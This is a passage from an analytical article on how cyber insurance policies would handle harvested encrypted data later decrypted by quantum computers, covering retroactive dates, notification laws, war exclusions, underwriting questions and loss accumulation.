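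Perhaps "again" only meant that the companies were repeating familiar advice, but a broker could easily read it the other way and tell a client to wait for a successor to ML-KEM. The summary also confused the lattice result with the undisclosed weaknesses, which were what the eight companies were responding to. In fairness to Hines, Anthropic and OpenAI did not confirm that the two were unrelated until the next day.

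### One theft, four dates

Suppose a health insurer renews its cyber policy every 1 January. In June 2026 an intruder copies the company's claim files. The company had encrypted the files with AES and the AES keys with RSA, and the intruder copies the encrypted keys too. In 2032 someone uses a quantum computer to decrypt the keys and reads the files. In 2033 the company finds its customers' diagnoses for sale and traces them to the theft. In 2034 the customers sue.

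The table compares a company that kept its insurer and its retroactive date of January 2020 with one that switched insurers in January 2030 and accepted that month as its new retroactive date.

| Trigger | Same insurer throughout | New insurer and new date in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence, if the copying counts | 2026 policy | 2026 policy, from the old insurer |
| Occurrence, if the decryption counts | 2032 policy | 2032 policy, from the new insurer |
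| Discovery, with no retroactive date | 2033 policy | 2033 policy, from the new insurer |
| Discovery, with a retroactive date | 2033 policy | None, if the copying counts |
| Claims-made, with a retroactive date | 2034 policy, or 2033 if the company gave notice that year | None, if the copying counts |

Real policies use most of these triggers, though occurrence cover is unusual in cyber insurance. At-Bay's *Cyber Insurance Policy Form* (2023) pays for the response to a network security event "first discovered" during the policy period, and that clause has no retroactive date. PropertyCasualty360's *ISO Commercial Cyber Product Replaced Part Three* (2021) gives an example from a standard US form in which a former employee breaks into a company's systems in 2016, the company discovers the break-in in 2020, and the 2020 policy pays. Zurich's *Cyber Solution Policy*, a UK wording, is stricter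 because, like Hiscox's specimen, it adds a retroactive date to the discovery test for breach costs.

Suppose the investigation and letters to customers cost $2 million in 2033, and the lawsuits cost $8 million in 2034. The company that stayed with its insurer could recover all $10 million, subject to its limits and deductibles. The company that switched would recover $2 million under a discovery clause like At-Bay's and nothing under one like Zurich's, although it had paid for insurance every year. Its old insurer would not pay for the lawsuits, because nobody made a claim before that cover ended in December 2029. Even the 36-month extended reporting period that Tokio Marine HCC offers would have run out in December 2032, before the company knew anything was wrong.

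Mondaq's *Pre-Retroactive Date Conduct Forecloses Coverage for BIPA Lawsuit* describes a US court's rejection of one way around a retroactive date. The conduct at issue took place two months before the policy's retroactive date of 20 February 2020. The parties seeking cover argued that, under one clause, the acts counted as having occurred in May 2020, when the policyholder received the lawsuit. The court ruled that this clause was about reporting claims and could not override the requirement that the acts follow the retroactive date. A company sued in 2034 would probably get the same answer if it relied on the date of the lawsuit. It would have a better argument if it relied on the decryption in 2032, because that is an actual event rather than a reporting rule.

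The simplest protection is to keep the old retroactive date when changing insurer, or to buy a policy without one. Reed Smith's *Navigating common exclusions in cyber policies* (2023) describes retroactive dates as common, but some insurers waive them. Sidlesham Parish Council's *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2025), which cost the small English council £308.26 before tax, gives the retroactive date as "Unlimited". Coalition's policy for the council of Barton upon Humber provides "Full Prior Acts Coverage" for £177. An insurer might hesitate to offer the same terms to a company with millions of medical records, but a broker can still ask for them.

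The last row of the table also depends on prompt notice. The company already knows that lawsuits are likely when the 2034 policy starts, and that knowledge could rule out cover under that policy. If it did not notify its insurer in 2033, it may have no cover under either policy.

### When the loss happens

The table leaves open whether the copying or the decryption counts as the incident. At the October insurance conference, Buselli of IBM asked, "When does the loss occur?" Hinton reported that his interviewer, Jacqueline Goralczyk, wondered whether regulators would date such an event to 2027, when the thief took the data, or to 2030, "because that's when we found out".

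Cowbell wrote in April that exposure begins when someone accesses the information, "not when it is ultimately used". Common policy wording tends to support this. Zurich requires that an event "first occurred" after the retroactive date, and Chubb uses almost the same words in its sample liability clause. The word "first" favours the earliest date. The intruder's entry in June 2026 would also meet Zurich's definition of a security event, which includes any unauthorised access to the company's systems.

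A policyholder with a 2030 retroactive date could answer that Zurich also insures privacy events, which include the unauthorised "disclosure or loss" of personal information. It could argue that the disclosure happened in 2032, because nobody could read the encrypted files before then. The insurer would reply that the definition also covers loss, and that the company lost control of the files in 2026. It could add that Zurich treats events as interrelated when they share an originating cause, and that the decryption depended on the theft. Judging from the wording alone, the insurer seems to have the better argument. No court can have tested it on quantum decryption, because nobody has yet decrypted stolen data this way.

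In lawsuits, Zurich's liability cover depends on the date of the policyholder's own wrongful act, such as the security failure that let the intruder in. That failure happened in 2026. But customers might also complain that the company waited six months in 2033 before warning them. That would be a new failure, after the retroactive date. The insurer would probably argue that the two failures are interrelated, but the company would have a better chance with this part of the claim than with the rest.

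Neither policyholders nor insurers will always favour the same answer. A company with generous occurrence cover in 2026 and a poor policy in 2032 would argue that the loss dates from the copying, and its 2026 insurer would argue that it dates from the decryption. A sentence in the policy stating which event sets the date would prevent most of this dispute, and a broker can ask for one at renewal.

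### Proving how someone read the data

Buselli also asked whether anyone could tell a quantum attack from a traditional one. The attacker would decrypt the stolen files on their own machine, which the victim's investigators would probably never see. The files offered for sale would look the same whether a quantum computer had recovered the keys, an employee had leaked them, or the thief had found an unencrypted copy elsewhere. Stored files are usually encrypted with AES, so an investigator would have good reason to suspect a stolen key first.

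For many claims, it would not matter how the thief read the data. Zurich's definitions of security and privacy events, for example, don't depend on the method. The method matters when a policy has separate terms for quantum attacks, such as an extra grant of cover, a lower limit or an exclusion. Under English and US law, the policyholder generally has to show that a loss falls within the cover, while the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies. A company whose only relevant cover was for quantum decryption would therefore have to prove what happened on a machine it had never examined. An insurer relying on a quantum exclusion would have the same difficulty.

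The undisclosed weaknesses add another possible cause of loss. If an ordinary computer can exploit them, cover limited to quantum attacks might not apply. Wording that covers the defeat of encryption by any method would avoid the problem.

Timing could be just as difficult to prove. Zurich puts the retroactive date in the clauses that grant cover, so the policyholder would probably have to show that the event came after it. The leaked files would give some evidence of when the data was stolen. If the newest record was from June 2026, the thief copied the data in that month or later, and probably not much later. For a company with a 2030 retroactive date, that evidence would help the insurer.

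### Whether copying unreadable data is a breach

A theft may count as a breach under an insurance policy even if the thief cannot read what was taken, though the company that was robbed might assume otherwise. In the example, the intruder entered the health insurer's systems without permission, which is enough for a security event under Zurich's wording. The definition of a privacy event also includes "reasonably suspected" disclosure or loss of personal information and makes no exception for encrypted data. If the health insurer had noticed the theft in 2026, its policy that year could have paid for an investigation.

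Traffic recorded in transit fits the wording much less well. Suppose someone taps the cable that carries medical reports from a clinic but never enters the health insurer's systems. Zurich's definition of a security event refers to the computer systems of the policyholder and its service providers, and it does not count telecommunications and internet companies as service providers, so the tap would probably not qualify. A privacy event requires personal information in the "care, custody or control" of the policyholder or a service provider, and lawyers could dispute whether a message on a telephone company's cable meets that test.

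The company might still be covered, because Zurich also counts a suspected violation of privacy regulations as a privacy event. A regulator might allege such a violation if the company had kept using outdated encryption. But cover would then depend on the regulator, and the company would have to be at fault. Clients should therefore ask whether the policy covers interception outside their own systems.

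### The exemption for encrypted data

US notification laws give companies a reason to treat the theft of encrypted files as harmless. According to International Association of Privacy Professionals research cited by Hinton, every state's breach-notification law exempts encrypted data, though some states withdraw the exemption if the decryption key is also compromised. Goralczyk said lawyers had often told clients after a theft that they were fine because the data was encrypted. She expected that advice to change "pretty rapidly".

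Chris Hickman, chief security officer of the encryption-management company Keyfactor, also wants the laws to change. He told Hinton that legislators wrote them when harvesting data for later decryption "didn't seem realistic", and that companies should tell people about a theft whether or not the data was encrypted. Keyfactor sells products for the move to post-quantum cryptography, so it could gain from more concern about old encryption, but his argument doesn't depend on that. If nobody tells a patient that a thief copied her records in 2026, she can't prepare for their exposure in 2032.

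Some exemption is worth keeping because it rewards companies for encrypting their data and spares people many letters about files that no one will ever read. A law could still require notice when the stolen data will stay sensitive for a long time and its keys depend on RSA or elliptic curves. Even that would do little about recorded traffic, because a company can't report an interception it never noticed.

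A change in the law would also move insured costs to an earlier year. Under current law, the health insurer might send no letters until 2033, and the 2033 policy would pay. If the law required letters about thefts of encrypted data and the company had detected this one in 2026, the 2026 policy would pay instead, at 2026 prices and without any dispute over a later retroactive date. The total could be higher, though, because insurers would pay for letters about many thefts that never led to harm.

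Zurich's breach coverage includes the cost of notices that no law requires, as long as the insurer consents. A policyholder could therefore ask Zurich for consent to warn its customers soon after the theft, without waiting for a new law.

A quantum computer that broke the RSA protection in the example would reveal the AES keys, so the company might lose its exemption from notifying customers in states that withdraw it when the key is compromised. It could then have to notify customers in 2033 of a theft that required no notice in 2026. This is an inference from the general rule, and the outcome would depend on the wording of each state's law.

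### A theft the company already knows about

Suppose the health insurer's security chief notices the copying within a week. She records that the files were encrypted, confirms that the law doesn't require notification letters, and closes the case. Her decision is reasonable under the notification laws, but the company could lose its insurance as a result.

Zurich's wording excludes circumstances that the "Control Group" knew about, or reasonably should have known about, before the policy began. That group includes the chief information security officer, the data protection officer and other officers responsible for technology, law or data. A circumstance can be any incident that "may give rise to" a claim. If customers sued in 2034, the insurer could produce the security chief's note as evidence that the company had known of such a circumstance since 2026.

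The company would answer that nobody expected a claim over files that nobody could read. That answer was fairly strong before December 2026. It weakened once the NSA and the AI companies publicly urged organisations to replace older encryption sooner, at least for stolen files whose keys depended on RSA or elliptic curves. The insurer would ask why the company had not re-examined its old incidents.

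A company can reduce this risk by reviewing thefts it once closed as harmless and notifying its current insurer of the serious ones before renewal. A known theft should be specific enough for such a notice. Waiting until after renewal could be too late, because Coalition's policy summary requires notice during the policy period, with up to 90 days more for a claim or incident that arises in the period's last 60 days.

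A company that gives notice may pay more at renewal, and Zurich's later policies would exclude a circumstance the company had already notified under another policy. If it were sued in 2034, the company would then depend on its 2026 policy, whose limit was chosen eight years earlier.

Zurich's wording also pays breach costs only if the company incurs them within 24 months of first learning of the event. If the security chief noticed the theft in June 2026, that period would end in June 2028, and the cost of letters sent in 2033 would fall outside it. The company could argue that the decryption was a new privacy event with its own 24 months, but the insurer could then say that the new event belonged to a different policy year. Early detection normally helps a policyholder, but here it could leave the company worse off than one that noticed nothing until 2033.

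A company that changes insurer would have to disclose an old theft again. In its summary, Coalition tells UK buyers that they must disclose "every material circumstance" that they know or ought to know, or at least enough to prompt the insurer to ask more. The health insurer would have to mention the 2026 theft when it switched in 2030, and its new insurer might well exclude it. Coalition's policy also lists a continuity date, which insurers commonly use as the cut-off for prior knowledge. A company that keeps renewing can often keep an early date. Staying with the same insurer is therefore worth more than a small saving on the premium, especially for a company that has had data stolen in the past.

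### State-backed attackers

Exclusions for state-backed attacks could matter more here than in an ordinary breach, because many people expect governments to be the first to own a code-breaking quantum computer. Lloyd's requires its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function, according to Latham & Watkins' *War Exclusion Developments in Cyber Insurance Policies* (2023). The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the market's insurers, has drafted model exclusion clauses.

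Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023) defines a cyber operation as the use of a computer system by or for a state to copy information, among other things. The theft in the example would meet that definition if a state was behind it. But, much like Tokio Marine HCC's exclusion, the clause applies only if the operation was part of a war or the immediate preparation for one, or if it did major harm to the essential services, security or defence of a country (an "impacted state"). Quietly copying one health insurer's files would ordinarily meet neither condition.

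Mass collection could be different. Suppose a state records traffic across another country's telephone network for a year and captures both military messages and a clinic's reports. In 2032 it reads everything, and the exposure of the military messages does major harm to the country's defence. An insurer could argue that the clinic's loss arose from the same operation that made the country an impacted state, even though the clinic had nothing to do with defence. The clinic would reply that the recordings were many separate operations. The clause has no rule for dividing them and sets no deadline for the harm to appear. The model's exception for computer systems outside the impacted state would not help the clinic.

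Small differences in drafting could decide such a case. The definition in Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) refers to disrupting, denying, degrading, manipulating or destroying information but does not mention copying, so a policyholder could argue that pure espionage falls outside it. The Lloyd's Market Association's LMA5564 is stricter and excludes any state cyber operation, however small. Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents* explains that LMA5565 allows cover for less serious state operations, up to limits set in the policy. A client should find out which model its insurer uses, because the same theft might be fully covered under one and not at all under another.

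The insurer would also have to show that a state was responsible. Lloyd's told its insurers to set out how the parties would agree on attribution, but the No. 4 model contains no procedure for this, so the parties would have to add one or rely on ordinary evidence. By 2033 little evidence might remain of a copying operation in 2026, and a state that wanted to keep its quantum computer secret would have a strong reason not to provide more.

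The drug company Merck's dispute over NotPetya shows how insurers can fail on this point, although the old wording was a large part of the reason. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under a property policy, and its insurers relied on a war exclusion. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* explains that a New Jersey court rejected the insurers' argument even though the CIA and later the UK blamed Russia for the attack. Insurers have since written clauses specifically for cyberattacks, so Merck's victory is only a rough guide to cases under them. Forrester's *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional* argues that the Iran war has turned such clauses into a practical test of what insurers cover, at what limit and at what price.

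The exclusion would not apply to criminals acting for themselves. Argetsinger (2024) writes that criminal groups are already stealing encrypted data to decrypt later, though most commentators focus more on states. A case involving both would be harder. For example, a state might copy files in 2026 and lose control of them in 2032, when criminals begin to blackmail the patients. The insurer could attribute the loss to the state's operation, while the policyholder could blame the criminals.

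State spies may care more about industrial secrets than about patients' data, and policies cover the theft of such secrets less well, whoever the thief is. Zurich excludes claims over the misappropriation of trade secrets, except for some inadvertent disclosures, and its cover for replacing data does not pay for a secret's market value. If a rival government decrypted a drug company's research in 2032, the policy might pay for the investigation but not for the lost competitive advantage.

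### Policies that say nothing about quantum computers

Currat and colleagues found that cyber policy terms remain ambiguous and that courts in some countries have yet to test them. A policy that doesn't mention quantum computers isn't necessarily worse for the buyer. If its definition of a security event includes any unauthorised access, the policy already covers theft by someone who later uses a quantum computer, subject to the dates and exclusions. Courts also often resolve a real ambiguity against the insurer that wrote the policy.

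If a clause names quantum attacks, as Cowbell's does, the insurer can't argue that it never meant to cover them. But the clause can also set a narrower definition or a lower limit, and an insurer might use it to argue that the general cover no longer applies to quantum losses. A broker comparing two policies should check what the clause adds to the ordinary cover for breaches and whether the retroactive date applies to it.

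Brokers may have to be the first to raise the subject of losses that appear years after a theft. Hickman said customers, especially in finance and healthcare, were worried about such losses, but he had not heard an insurer mention them. He added that he tends to see the technology side and that lawyers may be discussing the subject elsewhere.

### Data already protected by ML-KEM

The lattice result changes much less than a client might expect from Hines's headline. Suppose someone records traffic in June 2026 that the health insurer protected with ML-KEM. The published attack requires far too much computation to run, so the recording is still useless to whoever made it. The company therefore has no realistic prospect of a claim and, on any ordinary reading, nothing to notify.

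The result slightly increases the chance that someone will read the recording decades later, which affects the choice of policy wording. A clause that covers any quantum attack would include an improved version of Anthropic's method, but not a new attack that runs on an ordinary computer. A clause that covers the breaking of encryption by any method is therefore the safest choice for ML-KEM traffic too.

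The company would also be in a stronger position if customers sued, because they would have to explain why the company was careless to use a standard in which NIST had publicly restated its confidence on 3 December 2026. A company still using elliptic curves in 2032, after years of official warnings, would find it much harder to defend itself. ML-KEM could therefore reduce the cost of lawsuits even if it eventually failed. It would not reduce the cost of investigators and letters, because the company would have just as many customers to contact. For this data, the date conditions on first-party cover deserve at least as much attention as those on liability cover.

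The timing problem would also last longer. If anyone breaks ML-KEM at the sizes in use, it will probably happen well after RSA is broken, so a company that wanted cover for its 2026 traffic would have to keep its retroactive date through more renewals and perhaps several changes of insurer.

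## What insurers ask applicants, and how many policies one flaw could hit

Insurers can act on this risk before any claim by asking applicants how they encrypt their data, then charging more or refusing cover if the answers are poor. By early December 2026, few seem to have been asking.

Chris Hickman of Keyfactor told Hinton that he had not personally seen an insurer ask about post-quantum readiness on an application or at renewal. He had heard that more insurers were starting to ask when they wrote long-term policies. That would make sense, because an insurer can't reconsider a multi-year policy after twelve months.

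Bob Maley, chief security officer of the ratings firm Black Kite, reported more interest. Black Kite scans companies' internet-facing systems and sells its ratings to insurers and brokers, among others. On 21 October it added signs of quantum readiness to those ratings. Maley told Hinton that a number of insurance customers asked about the new measure as soon as Black Kite announced it.

Both accounts can be true, because an insurer that buys Black Kite's ratings can check an applicant's public systems without putting a question on the form. But asking a supplier about a new feature doesn't mean an insurer will change its prices because of it. Black Kite and Keyfactor also both sell products that benefit from concern about old encryption. Hickman's statement is a little more persuasive because Keyfactor would gain if companies believed their insurers were about to ask.

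Companies that sell technology are asked about post-quantum cryptography sooner. Hickman said the subject comes up almost every time a customer vets Keyfactor as a supplier, led by governments, financial institutions and telecommunications companies, largely because of regulation. A bank may therefore ask its software suppliers about it before any insurer asks the bank.

Insurers have moved faster on AI than on quantum attacks. According to Hinton (2026), in *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions*, Jeremiah Sahlberg of the consultancy Tevora was already seeing insurers ask about rules for using AI and inventories of AI systems. In *The emerging threat of quantum computing*, the broker Gallagher expects quantum attacks to become a focus for cyber underwriters.

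Maley told Hinton that insurers look only a year ahead when they set prices, and that an attack by quantum computer is further off than that. He added that harvesting, the theft of encrypted data to decrypt later, could happen within the year. He is right, but the losses would come later, and under many policies the claim would go to whoever insured the company by then. An insurer that expects to lose the client before 2036 has little financial reason to charge for the risk in 2026.

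### What the readiness figures measure

Black Kite found that about 21% of the companies it monitors, more than 68,600 of about 330,000, had at least one public system that supported hybrid post-quantum key exchange. Its research chief, Ferhat Dikbiyik, warned against reading too much into the figure. Large cloud providers turn the feature on by default, as Cloudflare has since 2022, so many companies probably have it without having chosen it. The connection between the provider and the company's servers may still use older encryption. An external scan also can't cover internal traffic, stored data or private connections to partners.

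None of the 30 senior security leaders in Keyfactor's survey, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, said they were deploying post-quantum cryptography, and two were testing it. Keyfactor described the findings as directional. The respondents were volunteers on a market research platform and answered before the NSA's advisory of 2 December.

Even a random sample of 30 would leave a lot of room for error. If 7% of all such organisations were deploying the new methods, a sample of that size would contain none of them about one time in nine. DigiCert (2026), which sells digital certificates, reported in July that 7% of organisations had deployed quantum-safe or hybrid methods across most of their certificates.

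| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DigiCert | Organisations planning, testing or implementing post-quantum projects | 87% |
| Entrust | Organisations that said they were actively moving to post-quantum cryptography | 38% worldwide, 40% in the US |
| Black Kite | Companies with at least one public system supporting hybrid key exchange | About 21% |
| DigiCert | Organisations with the new methods on most of their certificates | 7% |
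| Keyfactor | Security leaders who said they were deploying | 0 of 30 |

Entrust, which also sells encryption products, published its figures in *Digital Trust on a Deadline* (2026). Much of the spread between the figures comes from the wording. A company can say it is "planning" after holding a meeting, but moving most of its certificates to a new method takes years. The figures also cover different technology. Certificates depend on signatures, which "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks don't threaten. Those attacks threaten traffic protected by key exchange, which someone could be recording now. Black Kite's figure measures key exchange, so it is more relevant to this threat, although it covers only the outermost layer.

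An insurer may learn more from the attitudes in Keyfactor's survey than from the deployment count. Fifteen of the 30 leaders were very worried about harvesting and expected significant risk within five years, yet ten of those fifteen thought they had time to begin.

### Questions for an applicant

In April, PLUS listed "How do we underwrite quantum readiness?" among the questions facing insurers. Buselli of IBM gave a partial answer at the October conference, when asked what underwriters would look at over the next five years. Hinton reported that Buselli would start by asking whether the applicant has a cryptographic inventory, a list of where it uses encryption and which methods it uses. Most companies have never managed their encryption, because it came built into products they bought. Buselli didn't expect anyone to finish such a list, since systems keep changing, so an underwriter should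 look for a company that keeps updating one.

His next question was which data matters most. A retailer whose records will be worthless in three years needs less attention than a clinic, even if both use the same old encryption. His worry about trading partners that fail to upgrade together suggests asking about suppliers too. IDC's *Quantum Risk Is Already Here* (September 2026) offers buyers a 48-question framework and reports that fewer than 10% of vendors could produce evidence for the questions that mattered. An insurer that sent applicants all 48 questions would probably get many answers that were guesses.

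Guesses are a known weakness of application forms. Maley said that answers are "aspirational more often than they are false", because people describe the security programme they think they have. Such answers also put the applicant at risk, since an insurer may contest a claim if the form was materially wrong. According to Snape's *How Anthropic's Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears*, Rawley Lind of the consultancy West Monroe said in the spring that insurers increasingly wanted evidence they could verify. Black Kite's scans provide some of this evidence. Maley said that an application typically goes to a human underwriter instead of being approved automatically if the applicant scores above a set threshold on Black Kite's ransomware index.

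A yes-or-no question about post-quantum encryption would also become less useful over time. The same thing has happened with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Hinton (2026) reports in *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind* that between 90% and 100% of organisations now answer yes to the question on the broker Marsh's application tool, and that Marsh concluded the answer no longer does much to separate good risks from bad. One manufacturer that required a second factor on every account still lost £150,000 because it accepted codes sent by text message and an attacker got around them. If cloud providers keep switching on hybrid key exchange by default, nearly every applicant will eventually be able to answer yes to the post-quantum question, including those whose internal systems still use RSA.

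### Mosca's test

Keyfactor's survey report recommends a test from the quantum researcher Michele Mosca. A company adds the number of years its data must stay secret to the number of years its migration will take. If the total is greater than the number of years until Q-Day, the company is already late.

The total is how many years from now the last report sent under the old encryption will still need protection. A health insurer that needs five years to migrate and whose reports stay sensitive for 20 years has a total of 25 years. If Q-Day were ten years away, it would come 15 years too early.

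The table applies the test to three invented kinds of data, each with a five-year migration. The seven-year wait roughly matches Brit's revised market assumption. The ten-year wait roughly matches AXA XL's estimate of the time left to prepare, as Intelligent Insurer reported it, and the twenty-year wait roughly matches the far end of the range that Snape cited from the US Government Accountability Office.

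| Data | Secrecy + migration | Q-Day in 7 years | Q-Day in 10 years | Q-Day in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card numbers | 3 + 5 = 8 | 1 year late | In time | In time |
| Payroll records | 10 + 5 = 15 | 8 years late | 5 years late | In time |
| Medical reports | 20 + 5 = 25 | 18 years late | 15 years late | 5 years late |

The company is late for medical reports under every expert estimate of Q-Day, but whether it is late for card numbers depends on the estimate. An underwriter can therefore learn something useful from the test without settling on a date.

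A company that fails the test still has good reason to migrate quickly. If the health insurer finished in two years instead of five, it would still be late on all three estimates, but it would keep three years' worth of reports from being exposed. Migration time is also the number in the test that a company can control most.

The test measures exposure but not whether anyone has copied the data, so an insurer can't turn its result directly into a premium. No one can apply the test to the lattice result either, because nobody has a credible estimate of how many years away a practical attack on ML-KEM is.

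### Why a shared flaw is different

Good questions help an insurer choose between applicants. They do less to limit accumulation, the risk that one flaw leads to claims on many policies at once, because a thousand well-chosen policyholders may all depend on the same mathematics.

Suppose a hypothetical insurer has 1,000 policyholders. Each has a 1% chance of a breach in any year, independent of the others, and each breach costs the insurer $2 million. The insurer should expect about ten breaches a year, costing $20 million in total. It would see more than 20 in a year less than once every 500 years. With $30 million in premiums and $50 million in reserve, it could pay for 40 breaches in a year.

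Now suppose the only danger is a flaw in an encryption method that all 1,000 companies use, with a 1% chance each year that someone exploits it against all of them. The average is still ten breaches and $20 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it owes $2 billion, which is 25 times what it has. For comparison, US cyber insurance premiums totaled about $9.14 billion in 2024, according to Snape's July article.

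Years without claims can also mislead an insurer. After a decade of them, it might conclude that it was charging too much, and competitors might already have cut their prices. Adding policyholders makes losses from independent breaches more predictable, but if the policyholders share a flaw, it only increases the losses in the year that flaw is exploited.

### Shared suppliers, and Aon's view

Insurers worried about this pattern long before the lattice result, mostly because of shared suppliers. *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (2023), which Darren Pain wrote for the insurers' research association, describes how it happens. In May 2023 criminals exploited MOVEit, a program for transferring sensitive files, and breached the data of more than 60 million people at over 2,000 organisations that had little in common except the program.

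Concentration in cloud computing and card payments has made such events easier to imagine. The reinsurer Swiss Re's research institute calculated that three firms controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024 and that three companies process 97% of credit card transactions (Hinton, 2026, in *Swiss Re*). The institute said that "extreme cyber accumulation" by definition exceeds what private insurers can carry, which is hard to dispute but doesn't indicate how large a loss has to be. Swiss Re wants governments and capital markets to share such losses, and as a reinsurer it would benefit if they did.

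Mythos prompted a related warning in the spring. Lind and his colleague Trevor Jones said criminals with advanced AI could use one flaw in widely used software to attack thousands of companies at once. Jones expected claims to become more frequent before they became more severe.

Even earlier, in *The Coming of Quantum* (Feller, 2023), Rory Egan, then head of cyber analytics at Aon's reinsurance business, said quantum computers created "several potentially systemic scenarios", including mass break-ins and data breaches. He regarded these as familiar disasters that quantum computing could "turbo-charge". Christopher Lay of the Insurance Institute of London was more concerned about a "cliff edge" on an unknown date.

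Snape's article of 8 December 2026 linked the post-quantum push to accumulation. It also warned of long-tail claims from stolen data, which could arise even if the industry beats Q-Day, as Aon's Peter Zimmerli hoped it would. If companies replace their old encryption in time, the owner of a quantum computer will find few live systems to attack, and Lay's cliff edge disappears. But upgrades can't protect data that has already been recorded or copied, so insurers would instead face losses that build up more slowly, over many policy years.

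Zimmerli's hope depends on companies moving much faster than Keyfactor's respondents were. Buselli, who also thought a catastrophe unlikely, relied on the same assumption.

### What keeps the losses apart

The hypothetical $2 billion loss assumed that an attacker would strike every policyholder in the same year. Several things make that unlikely with harvested data.

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 companies sent sensitive data under RSA or elliptic curves, that thieves copied data from 150 of them, that 60 of those data sets are still worth reading on Q-Day, and that the machine's owner decrypts 15 a year. The insurer would face $30 million in extra claims a year for four years, or $120 million in total. That would more than double its normal losses, but the insurer could raise prices and survive. All these numbers are guesses, and the result depends on each of them.

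At first, the cost of each decryption matters most. Brit's specialists expected quantum computers to be few, expensive and tightly controlled, and said the criminal groups behind most cyber claims prefer quick, cheap work. A company's encryption setup also matters. Modern connections normally use a fresh key each time, so an attacker has to break each recording separately. An older method, RSA key transport, protects every connection with the same long-term key, so breaking that key exposes all the recorded traffic. Black Kite found at least one server using the older method at more than 500 companies, about one in 630.

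Cost gives much less protection when many companies depend on one key. If a payroll provider encrypted 300 clients' records with one RSA key, a single decryption could produce 300 claims. A software update with a forged signature could reach all the publisher's customers. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, suspected state hackers hid malicious code in a software company's genuine updates, and as many as 18,000 companies may have received it. The estimated insured loss was only $90 million, or about $5,000 for each of those companies. Pain attributed the low loss to defences that limit the spread of such attacks, and to luck. A criminal group with the same access might have cost insurers far more.

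The lattice result does not change this limit on accumulation, because the attack requires far too much computation to run. The limit would mostly disappear if attackers could exploit the undisclosed weaknesses on an ordinary computer with little computation.

Some data also loses its value with age, which leaves attackers fewer targets worth pursuing. J. Foster Davis of BreachBits, a security firm that works with Brit, said that nobody cares about a ten-year-old email arranging lunch, while health records, biometric data and national insurance numbers keep their value. But age protects an insurer only by discouraging attackers. Once someone has published a file of old records, the cost of notifying people by letter depends on how many are in the file, and a lawsuit may cost as much as one over new records.

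Staggered discovery also helps insurers by spreading claims over several years. Even an ordinary software flaw produces some delay between attacks and claims. In October 2026 attackers began exploiting PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the language behind roughly 70% of websites whose server software is known. Hinton (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* that by 4 November attackers had made millions of attempts, but insurers had not received a large number of claims, and that Coalition expected the claims to follow within weeks. With harvested data, the delay could last years.

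A long delay gives an insurer time to raise prices or add exclusions after the first few claims. Policyholders who discover their losses later might no longer be covered.

One public event could cause claims that would otherwise be staggered to arrive together. If a government announced in 2034 that someone had broken RSA, companies would review their old incidents and notify insurers of every theft of encrypted files they could find. Some would pay for investigations straight away. Customers might sue without proof that anyone had read their records. Pain noted that in some jurisdictions people can sue after a breach that substantially raises their risk of future harm, even if they have not suffered any yet. Insurers would receive hundreds of claims and notices in the same few months, even if the attacker had decrypted only a handful of files.

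### When everyone uses ML-KEM

As companies follow official advice, more of an insurer's clients will depend on ML-KEM. This makes each client safer, but it also means that many of them rely on the same standard, and the lattice result shows that confidence in a standard can change within a day.

Suppose that in the invented portfolio RSA has a 10% chance of failing within 15 years and ML-KEM has a 0.5% chance. An insurer should want all 1,000 companies to move to ML-KEM, because the bad year would then be 20 times less likely, although the losses would be just as large if it happened. The insurer can reduce the remaining risk by finding out which clients could switch methods quickly, because a company that needs three months to replace ML-KEM would expose much less new traffic after a break than one that needs six years. It can also encourage some clients to add a method based on different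 mathematics, as CIRG recommended, so that a single discovery would not affect every client.
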